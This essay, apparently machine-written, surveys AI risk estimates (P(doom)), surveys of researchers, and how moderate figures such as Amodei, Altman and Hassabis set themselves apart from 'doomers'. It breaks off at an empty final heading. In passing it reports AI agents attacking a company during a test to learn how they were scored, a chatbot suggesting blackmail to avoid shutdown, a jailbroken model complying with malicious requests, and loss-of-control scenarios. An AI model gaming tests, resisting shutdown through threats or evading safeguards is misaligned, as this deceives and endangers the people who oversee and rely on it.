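# Moderate AI safety figures and their distance from high estimates of catastrophe

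## Doomers, moderates and the question of distance

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, and might even kill everyone. They disagree about how likely this is and what to do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with present methods would end in human extinction, and they want a halt. Many others take the danger seriously but do not think disaster is nearly certain. They ask instead for incident reporting, outside testing of new models, audits and published safety plans. They often add that they are not "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think AI catastrophe is likely.

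A person can distance themselves from doomers explicitly, with a disclaimer such as "I am not a doomer". They can also do it by giving a lower estimate of catastrophe, talking more about benefits, or criticising those who expect disaster. Whether distancing helps or harms AI safeguards is a practical question, and it is easy to get confused about because people use the labels and estimates loosely.

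### What "AI catastrophe" covers

Most of the warnings concern loss of control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), this happens when people give an AI system a goal and let it work with less and less supervision, and the system takes dangerous or illegal steps to reach the goal. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test, mainly to find out how the test scored them. Nobody died, and mass death would require several further steps. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology,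 replied that making such a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and that an attempt would more likely fail.

Loss of control is a cause. The outcome that people attach a probability to varies a great deal:

- Soares means "literally everyone on the planet dying".
- Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research group, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A world in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over their future would count.
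- The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.
- The MIT AI Risk Initiative set the bar at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Its panel of over 270 experts put the chance at 10% if nobody adds further safeguards, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* relates.

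A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The MIT panel's 10% and a 10% chance of extinction look alike in a headline, but they refer to very different outcomes.

### What P(doom) measures

P(doom) is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as forum slang among rationalists, a community of writers interested in reasoning and AI risk, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The number depends on the definition of doom and on the time span, which often gets lost. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on keeping AI systems to human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article instead uses "this decade", which most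 readers will take to end in 2030.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter at least as much. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% and compares it to a coin toss, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His figure assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who shares his 50% but gives superintelligence only a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 could honestly quote either 50% or 20%, because their unconditional estimate of extinction from superintelligence that arrives by then is 0.5 × 0.4.

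P(doom) also does not rest on a record of past cases, as an insurer's estimate does. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent deep learning, conceded to the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, arguing in Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that these are not. Grace answers such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She grants that the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable, but points out that any decision to regulate or rush a technology already involves a guess about harms, usually an unstated one. Her argument seems right and justifies asking for the numbers, but it gives little reason to care about the gap between 10% and 15%.

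### Published estimates

The table lists the figures that come up most often. The people in it include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, and Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, founded a research non-profit and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute.

| Who | Date and place | Figure | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
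| Kokotajlo | April 2025, podcast | 70–80% | "Doom" |
| Christiano | April 2023, blog post | about 50% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Christiano | same post | about 20% | Most humans die within the same ten years |
| Hinton | June 2024, public question session | 10–20%, or over 50% on his own judgement alone | Existential catastrophe from AI |
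| Hinton | September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hubinger | September 2026, post on X | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2023, podcast | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Amodei | September 2025, interview with Axios | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
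| AI researchers, in Grace's survey | December 2024, results in September 2026 | median 10%, mean 18% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |

Several of these estimates change when other people repeat them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that Kokotajlo sees about an 80% chance that AI "kills everyone", which combines the top of Kokotajlo's range with the narrowest reading of doom. Hinton agreed on *Newsnight* that somebody else's 10% was reasonable, but NDTV reported it as his own estimate. His two figures from 2024 differ because one is the estimate he reached himself and the other is lower to allow for the views of colleagues who worry less. Hubinger's number is personal, and he added that the risk from models available today is low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* made this clear, but plenty of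 other coverage loosely attached the figure to Anthropic.

Christiano has since dropped the 50% figure. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", a remark that opens *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This is vaguer than 50% but sounds more urgent, because his earlier estimate covered a period that began only once powerful AI existed.

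### The survey of AI researchers

Grace's survey comes closest to showing what the field as a whole thinks. Her team surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, most of whom have no professional stake in the safety debate. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers took part in the latest round, that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The mean and median in the table come from SMARTmania and are based on 1,489 answers.

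The previous round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, and their answers varied with the wording of the question. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three questions. One asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5% for the first two wordings and 10% for the third, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could end badly and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. A group of people who had thought the question through would not produce that pattern. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The 2024 median of 10% probably pools the three wordings,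 so it is not good evidence that concern doubled in a year.

The other worry is that the researchers who respond may not be representative. *Scientific American* titled its piece on the 2023 results *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part in 2023, and roughly a tenth did in 2024. AI Impacts has a decent reply for 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who started reached the end, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. That last point is also a reason to doubt the estimate, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The 5% median shows that alarm isn't confined to activists, but it isn't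 an informed forecast.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a nearly identical question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, which likely accounts for much of the gap.

### When the label and the number come apart

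News outlets use "doomer" more loosely than to mean a person with a high P(doom). Insider.gr's summary uses it for people who predict a catastrophic outcome, while the Los Angeles Times uses it for people who have long worried that AI agents might do something harmful by accident. Hubinger is not a doomer in the first sense, since he puts the chance of survival at up to 90%, but he plainly is one in the second, along with much of his profession.

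Amodei is the hardest person to classify. He told the *Big Technology* podcast in 2025 that being called a doomer makes him very angry, and he has criticised "doomerism" in his essays, but the estimates in the table are his. The range of 10 to 25% comes from the podcast of October 2023, when he combined failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflict that AI might provoke. His 25% from 2025 is for things going "really, really badly", which he did not define as extinction. By September 2026 the range was circulating without either description. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, had found it in an online encyclopaedia and took it as Amodei's probability of "something bad happening". Ronacher does not expect extinction and worries mostly about what AI does to people's lives, so he means something different again by doom. In the same week, Euronews'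 *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei, as the man warning that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the idea nonsense.

A person can consistently reject the label "doomer" and still estimate a probability of catastrophe that would frighten most listeners. Amodei objects to the belief that disaster is inevitable and to the politics he associates with it. A listener who hears "not a doomer" may well conclude that he thinks the risk is tiny.

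### Radical flanks and boundary work

Sociologists who study other movements call the part of a movement with the strongest claims or demands its radical flank. In AI safety, this flank consists of people who think catastrophe is probable and call for a halt to advanced systems. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderates caused by the presence of such a flank, which can increase or decrease that support.

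Herbert Haines gave the idea its standard form in a 1984 article and a 1988 book about the American civil rights movement. He traced the income of the main organisations from the late 1950s to 1970 and found that moderate ones received more outside money, including from foundations, corporations and the federal government, as more militant groups gained attention. In his view, the militants had a positive effect because donors turned to the moderates as people they could deal with. The evidence is mostly a matter of timing, and much else happened in those years that might have increased donations.

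Association with radicals probably hurt moderates in the American labour movement. In May 1886 somebody threw a bomb at police during a rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago, and a court convicted eight anarchists. The Knights of Labor, then the country's largest labour organisation, had nothing to do with the bomb, and its leader, Terence Powderly, loudly denounced the anarchists. His denunciations did not stop the Knights from losing most of their members within a few years. Failed strikes and quarrels with the craft unions explain some of the decline, and historians disagree about how much to blame on Haymarket.

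Powderly was attempting boundary work, a group's effort to mark who counts as a credible member. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists separate science from other things. His best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured to the public. When Tyndall was competing with clergymen for authority, he presented science as practical and grounded in experiment. When his rivals were engineers, he presented it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were fair enough, and he chose between them according to whom he needed to exclude. The disclaimer on AI works in a similar way. It separates the speaker from people who want to shut down the industry when the listener is a senator, and from people considered unscientific when the listeners are fellow researchers.

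### Why "moderate" and "radical" are disputed words

Writers in the AI safety community have objected to both terms. One complaint is that hardly anyone wants to be called a radical, so the word casts allies as outsiders. Another is that the word suggests the people it describes have overestimated the danger. If everybody agreed that AI was about to kill them, few would call stopping it radical, however much political upheaval it took. Some prefer narrower names, such as "marginalists" for those who seek small improvements in what companies do.

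The objections are fair, and the words also conflate a belief about risk with a demand about policy. Christiano put the odds of catastrophe at about one in two and went to work inside a government institute. Someone else might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still want a halt, believing that no company should impose that risk on everyone. For judging the effects of distancing, "moderate" is most usefully defined as someone who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, rejects the view that disaster is near certain, and backs limited safeguards. The word then describes a position without implying that it is right.

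### The question in testable form

Whether distancing "works" is too vague to check. It might change at least three things, and they need separate measurements.

- Support for the moderate's own proposal. Researchers could show two random groups the same speaker arguing for mandatory incident reporting, with the disclaimer in one version only, and compare how many people back the measure.
- The range of measures that people think reasonable. The same groups could rate a ladder of policies, from reporting through audits and licensing to a halt. A disclaimer might well raise support for reporting while making licensing look extreme.
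- The willingness of allies to work together. This would show up in joint letters, shared funding and coalitions, and a one-off experiment on the public would miss it.

Such a design also has to separate the effect of a radical flank from the effect of moderates distancing themselves from it. Haines's effect comes from the flank's existence, whatever moderates do about it. Moderates might benefit from the contrast without criticising anyone, or they might have to distance themselves publicly before an audience notices that there are two camps. Distinguishing these possibilities takes four versions of the test, varying whether the audience sees a radical and whether the moderate gives the disclaimer.

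Evidence from real campaigns is harder to interpret because moderates tend to distance themselves from radicals just after the radicals have become unpopular, as Powderly did after Haymarket. If the moderates then lose support, the loss may have begun before they distanced themselves.

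## How moderates set themselves apart

Powderly distanced the Knights of Labor from the anarchists by denouncing them. People who worry about AI can also use gentler methods, such as adding disclaimers, giving low estimates of catastrophe, talking about benefits, choosing calmer words or asking only for modest rules. Some of these methods involve criticising people on the radical flank, while others only shift the emphasis. The two are easy to confuse because the same person often does both in one interview.

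Amodei is the best-documented case because he has published both his views on AI risk and advice on how to talk about it. Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* (2026).

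### Refusing the label

Amodei has turned down the word on three prominent occasions, using it in four different senses:

- In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, complained that people take him for a doomer who thinks AI will be "mostly bad or dangerous". He does not think that at all, he wrote. He concentrates on risks because they are the only thing standing between people and a very good future.
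- In July 2025, on the *Big Technology* podcast, a doomer was someone who "wants to slow things down". In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei answers with the story of his father, who died of a disease whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years of his death. He wanted listeners to know that he understands what a delay costs.
- Later in the same interview, doomers were people who say they know that nobody can build AI safely.
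- In January 2026 Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, widened the word to cover anyone who thinks about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way", whether or not they believe that doom is inevitable.

None of these senses is a probability, and a listener can't tell which one the speaker is denying. The four denials also have different targets. The one from 2024 only corrects a misreading. When Amodei talked about his father, he attacked enthusiasts for faster AI who call him a doomer and, in his view, have no moral standing to do so. Only the last two are aimed at the radical flank.

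Altman's disclaimer is narrower because it concerns only unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), he said in December 2025 that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reported that he has also used the phrase "jobs doomerism" in a post on X. He expects people to invent new kinds of work eventually, although he thinks the next few years will be hard. But in his best-known statement about human survival, from 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

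In a TED talk in April 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now works mostly on AI risk, called himself a doer rather than a doomer, then explained his plan for an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Six months later he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio rejects the doomer label but backs one of the main demands of people with high estimates of catastrophe, so rejecting the label is a poor guide to what a person wants governments to do.

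### Giving a low number or none

Between his estimates of October 2023 and September 2025, Amodei avoided the question at least once. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, the host asked at what level the risk from AI becomes "existential". Amodei replied by explaining Anthropic's AI safety levels, a scale modelled on the one laboratories use for dangerous germs. At level 2, where Anthropic's models then stood, the risks are comparable to those of other technologies. At level 3, a model could guide an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that now takes something like a doctorate in virology. He thought this could raise the number of people able to do such things from tens of thousands to tens of millions unless companies added protections. He gave no probability of catastrophe and did not say which level would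 be existential.

He does give numerical forecasts about AI progress. At the same event he said he was 70 or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel laureates across many fields within about two to four years. In July 2025 he put the chance that progress would stall within two years at 20 or 25%.

On the podcast he said he dislikes a single figure for disaster because people hear "5 or 10%" and imagine a company rolling dice once, whereas he sees a game with many steps. A company builds a model, tests it, and then decides how to build the next one, with stricter tests as the models get stronger. If the warning signs grow faster than the protections, it can speak up or slow down. This is a fair point about how the risk arises, but it doesn't by itself make the total smaller. If each of ten successive models carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would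 be nearly 10%. The steps only help if somebody stops when the risk of the next one looks too high.

*The Adolescence of Technology* opens with three rules for discussing AI risk: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. Under the second rule, Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", because AI may advance more slowly than he imagines or the dangers may not materialise. But he also describes likelihoods, saying that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) has a "measurable probability". He gives no figure for either. Good odds are as consistent with a 2% risk as with the 25% he had given Axios four months earlier, and a reader new to the subject would probably guess something closer to 2%.

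Hassabis declines on principle to put a number on P(doom). He told Axios that it is "non-zero" but dismissed precise percentages as nonsense because nobody knows, according to TeamDay's online summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Taken literally, his objection applies equally to Amodei's 25%, Yudkowsky's near-certainty and the confident zero that some sceptics offer.

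Others give an estimate and present it as low. In late 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that she had to stay an optimist and would lean towards the lower side, at perhaps 15%. That is three times the median answer AI researchers gave to the most general question in Grace's survey the same year. Whether an estimate sets someone apart from doomers depends on whose estimates it is compared with, and Khan's listeners had been hearing about people who put the probability far higher.

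### Leading with benefits

Amodei normally leads with AI's risks, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he gave four reasons. He thinks talking about risks has more effect, because they depend on what people do, while market forces will deliver most of the benefits regardless. He also thinks a company that praises its own product sounds like a propagandist. Leaders who describe the world after advanced AI often talk like prophets, which he finds off-putting. Finally, he says the small community that discusses radical futures tends to sound like science fiction, with uploaded minds and space travel, so most people take it less seriously.

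He then made an exception and wrote at length about benefits, since fear "is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough". The essay covers biology, mental health, poverty, peace and work. Its best-known prediction is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be*, ITPro pointed out that the essay followed a similar one by Altman and that both appeared while their companies were looking for funding, though it said this might be a coincidence. Amodei returned to his usual emphasis in his next long essay on the subject, which was about dangers.

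Hassabis routinely leads with AI's benefits. In February 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he expects a renaissance after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years. The theme of a conversation that Hassabis and Manyika (2026) published in the journal *Daedalus* is its title, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. In an interview at Stanford in June 2026, he recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). His main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a Nobel Prize. A listener who heard only these interviews would know that Hassabis expects disruption, but might never learn that he signed a statement about extinction.

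Altman tends to acknowledge fears about AI and then offer reassurance. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon" and close to building digital superintelligence, but that so far it was much less weird than one would expect. A month later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he agreed with nearly all of his host's worries but still offered a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. In the same post, he predicted that technological progress would make the future "unbelievably good", as Fortune (2026) reported.

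Stressing benefits in this way does not criticise people who give high estimates of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that AI under human control would cure diseases, because their dispute with the laboratories is over whether people will stay in control. Amodei's version is the most closely argued of the three. He treats the size of the benefits as a reason to worry about losing them, which connects his hopeful essay to his frightening one. Altman mostly presents benefits and risks side by side without connecting them.

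### Criticising two extremes

Moderates who openly criticize the doomers usually criticize the opposite camp too. Near the end of the July 2025 interview, Amodei said that he had looked at the doomers' arguments and that they were "gobbledygook". He accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but called the idea that anyone can logically prove AI can never be safe nonsense. He also criticized people "sitting on $20 trillion of capital" who want no regulation for ten years and accuse anybody worried about safety of wanting to control the industry. He called both positions intellectually and morally unserious. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reported both criticisms.

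Amodei criticizes both doomers and investors, but he faults the doomers for bad arguments and the investors for bad motives, with "dollar signs" in their eyes. He also chose an easily refuted version of the doomers' position, the claim to have proof that safe AI is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares object to present methods, which doesn't require such a proof.

Amodei's rule against doomerism includes a claim about history. He says that when concern about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensational social media accounts. Without naming anyone, he says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. In his account, a backlash followed, AI became a partisan issue, and by 2025 opportunity rather than risk was driving political decisions. This is the clearest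 statement by a laboratory leader that the radical flank has hurt the moderates, but he offers it as his impression, and a new administration in Washington would also explain much of the change. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the reviewer thezvi liked much of Amodei's essay but had serious objections to it.

The essay then returns to two extremes, people who think AI will simply do as it is told, like a robot vacuum cleaner, and people who think training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. Amodei rejects the second claim as too theoretical. In a footnote, he calls prophecies of doom and prophecies of salvation unhelpful for the same reasons. He also takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*, between those who expect AI to transform the world within days and those who expect it to add very little. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological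 Adolescence* describes the newer essay as the work of an "adult in the room" on a middle path, which is presumably close to how he intended it.

Amodei does not treat the danger as remote. After warning against the language of science fiction, he describes AI that exterminates humanity because people eat animals, and AI that believes it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He offers these as examples of how strange a failure might be, and says that nobody needs to believe in any particular one. His warning is mostly about certainty and style, and he still expresses a good deal of alarm.

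Altman avoids arguing directly with people who give high estimates of catastrophe, and he warns about the effects of fear without calling it unfounded. After the attack on his house, he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" without saying whose rhetoric he meant. Platformer replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he worries about AI escaping human control, but also thinks fear of this could help a few companies or people gain control of the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

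Who counts as extreme depends on the speaker's own position. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Amodei, who had spent three months telling people to avoid doomerism, now faced much the same charge. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, publicly called the description wrong and said such caricatures encourage tribalism when companies urgently need to cooperate on safety. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, as summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Hassabis disputed forecasts from several sides without commenting on what kind of people hold them. He thought Amodei's five-year forecast of job losses much too fast and Elon Musk's talk of a singularity premature, and he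 also rejected Yann LeCun's view that the technology behind today's models is a dead end.

### Asking for limited rules

Amodei's third rule, to intervene as surgically as possible, separates him on policy from people with high estimates of catastrophe. He argues that a company that restrains itself acts on its own belief, while a law imposes burdens on people who think the risk is imaginary, and he grants some chance that they are right. Rules written early may also miss the real danger. He writes that some lines in Anthropic's own safety policy seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly. Tests that waste time without making anything safer would also discredit later laws.

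Amodei wants legislation in stages. Companies would first have to disclose how they test their models and what problems they find. The disclosures would show how serious the dangers are, and lawmakers could then write narrow rules against those supported by good evidence. Anthropic supported two disclosure laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei says both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also says there is a decent chance that much stronger action will be necessary, once there is better evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

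The plan depends on evidence arriving early enough for a legislature to act on it. Amodei thinks AI smarter than Nobel laureates could be one or two years away, and legislatures often take that long over a single bill. He acknowledges that the clock is ticking but doesn't explain how the second stage would happen in time.

He writes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would carry on, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He proposes denying those states advanced chips for a few years and using some of the lead to build AI more carefully. In the 2025 interview he had been a little more open to slowing down, saying that if models got several years more capable while the techniques for controlling them stayed where they were, he would call for everyone to slow down a lot. By September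 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking for a more measured pace.

Hassabis went further than Amodei on the question of a pause. Asked at Davos whether he would support one if every other company and country agreed to it, he said he thought so. This was easy to say because few people expect such an agreement soon, but it means that his disagreement with people who want a halt is partly about whether one is possible.

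Altman's position is harder to classify. After the attack he wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. The Decoder quoted him as saying that the solution was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody holds what he called the "ring of power". But Platformer reported that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. The reporting requirement is a safeguard of a sort, but readers who consider Altman a moderate because of his essays would expect him to support more rules than OpenAI has.

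### Choosing neutral words

Amodei avoids two of the field's most common terms, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. On the podcast he said that both terms were meaningless and sounded like marketing, designed to "activate people's dopamine". He uses "powerful AI" for what others call AGI, and defines it by its abilities. It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work for days or weeks without supervision, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. On reflection, this description is at least as alarming as "superintelligence", but it sounds more technical. He likewise puts the danger of AI taking over the world under "autonomy risks".

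OpenAI has also toned down its language. Altman was writing about event horizons eleven months before the company published a new statement of principles under his name in 2026. TechRadar noticed that the statement mentioned AGI only in passing and was mostly about making AI widely available, although OpenAI was founded to create AGI for everyone's benefit.

Plain words can also make a message more frightening. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and founded the research non-profit Palisade Research, has dropped jargon because people outside the field don't know what terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Like Amodei, he set out to sound less like the forums where these ideas started,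 but his tone is the opposite of Amodei's.

### The safety institutes

Governments have also chosen calmer words. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models and study their dangers. The British government said its institute's work ranged from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk" of people losing control of AI completely. With this phrase, officials put extinction within the institute's remit while signalling that they did not expect it. Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

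| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, 14 February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 3 June 2025 |
| Gained | A team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence and security agencies | The role of industry's main contact in government for testing, assessments of rival countries' AI, and the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American companies |
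| Lost | Any focus on bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as its stated purpose |
| Kept | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons |

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said when he announced the change that the institute's work would stay the same. Its research on catastrophe largely did, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme to fund alignment research. But it gave up its work on social issues, so the British renaming distanced it far more from people worried about bias and online speech than from people worried about extinction.

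The American change was more sharply political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the institute's research partners dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". Lutnick wanted the new centre to look at "demonstrable risks", a phrase that favours threats people can test for today over ones that depend on future systems. Ministers and officials made these choices, so the choices are weak evidence of how the institutes' scientists wanted to present themselves.

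Both bodies report what models can do, and neither regularly publishes an overall probability of catastrophe. In a December 2025 review of trends, the British institute wrote that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Their success rate on its simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The American centre reported in September 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its protections, compared with 8% for American models. Ministers can act on such figures without settling whether humanity will survive, and sceptics and doomers can both accept them. Readers still have to judge for themselves whether results such as hacking scores point to catastrophe.

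Bengio faced the same problem as chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. Published in February 2026, the report discusses loss of control at length but doesn't average the experts' guesses into a figure. It notes that they disagree widely, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others thinking them likely enough, or severe enough, to deserve attention now. It then explains that loss of control would require systems with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that gives them the chance. Readers can see which of these conditions present systems already meet, but a politician who wants to know how worried to be can't tell how many experts hold each opinion.

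### Researchers and advocates

Researchers' criticism of people with high estimates of catastrophe tends to be more specific than Amodei's. The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. He called the risk of AI takeover enormously important but found the book's argument for near-certain extinction weak. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that many plans for making AI safe rely on concentrating control in a few hands, and that people who care about safety should look for approaches that leave more room for experiment. She has also urged Congress to adopt transparency requirements, outside audits and incident reporting. Neither MacAskill nor Toner described the people who disagreed with them as religious.

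Campaign groups have also been changing their emphasis, but they are doing so to reach more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that groups worried about extinction were paying online video makers to cover AI. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos it put on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition that Bengio signed, had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

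The videos don't always include the direst forecasts. Some explain how researchers measure the speed of AI progress, and others show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways. A Berkeley fellowship that trained experienced creators required 60% of their output over eight weeks to cover AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Inquirer doesn't report how many funded videos leave out extinction, and ControlAI has also paid for one called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships, which may partly explain the milder material.

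Other incentives encourage alarm. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, made one about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

Choosing milder subjects does not make these groups moderates. ControlAI's staff have not lowered their estimates or criticised anyone who gives a high one, and a viewer who follows the sponsor's link will find the full warning. Nor does condemning the attack on Sam Altman's house make the Future of Life Institute moderate. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). He was separating his cause from a crime, and someone who thinks extinction likely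 can condemn a firebombing without changing their view of AI.

Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, came closer to distancing himself. After taking ControlAI's sponsorship, he told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and added that he is a very optimistic person. He had interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel, without a sponsor.

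## Sincere belief or tactics

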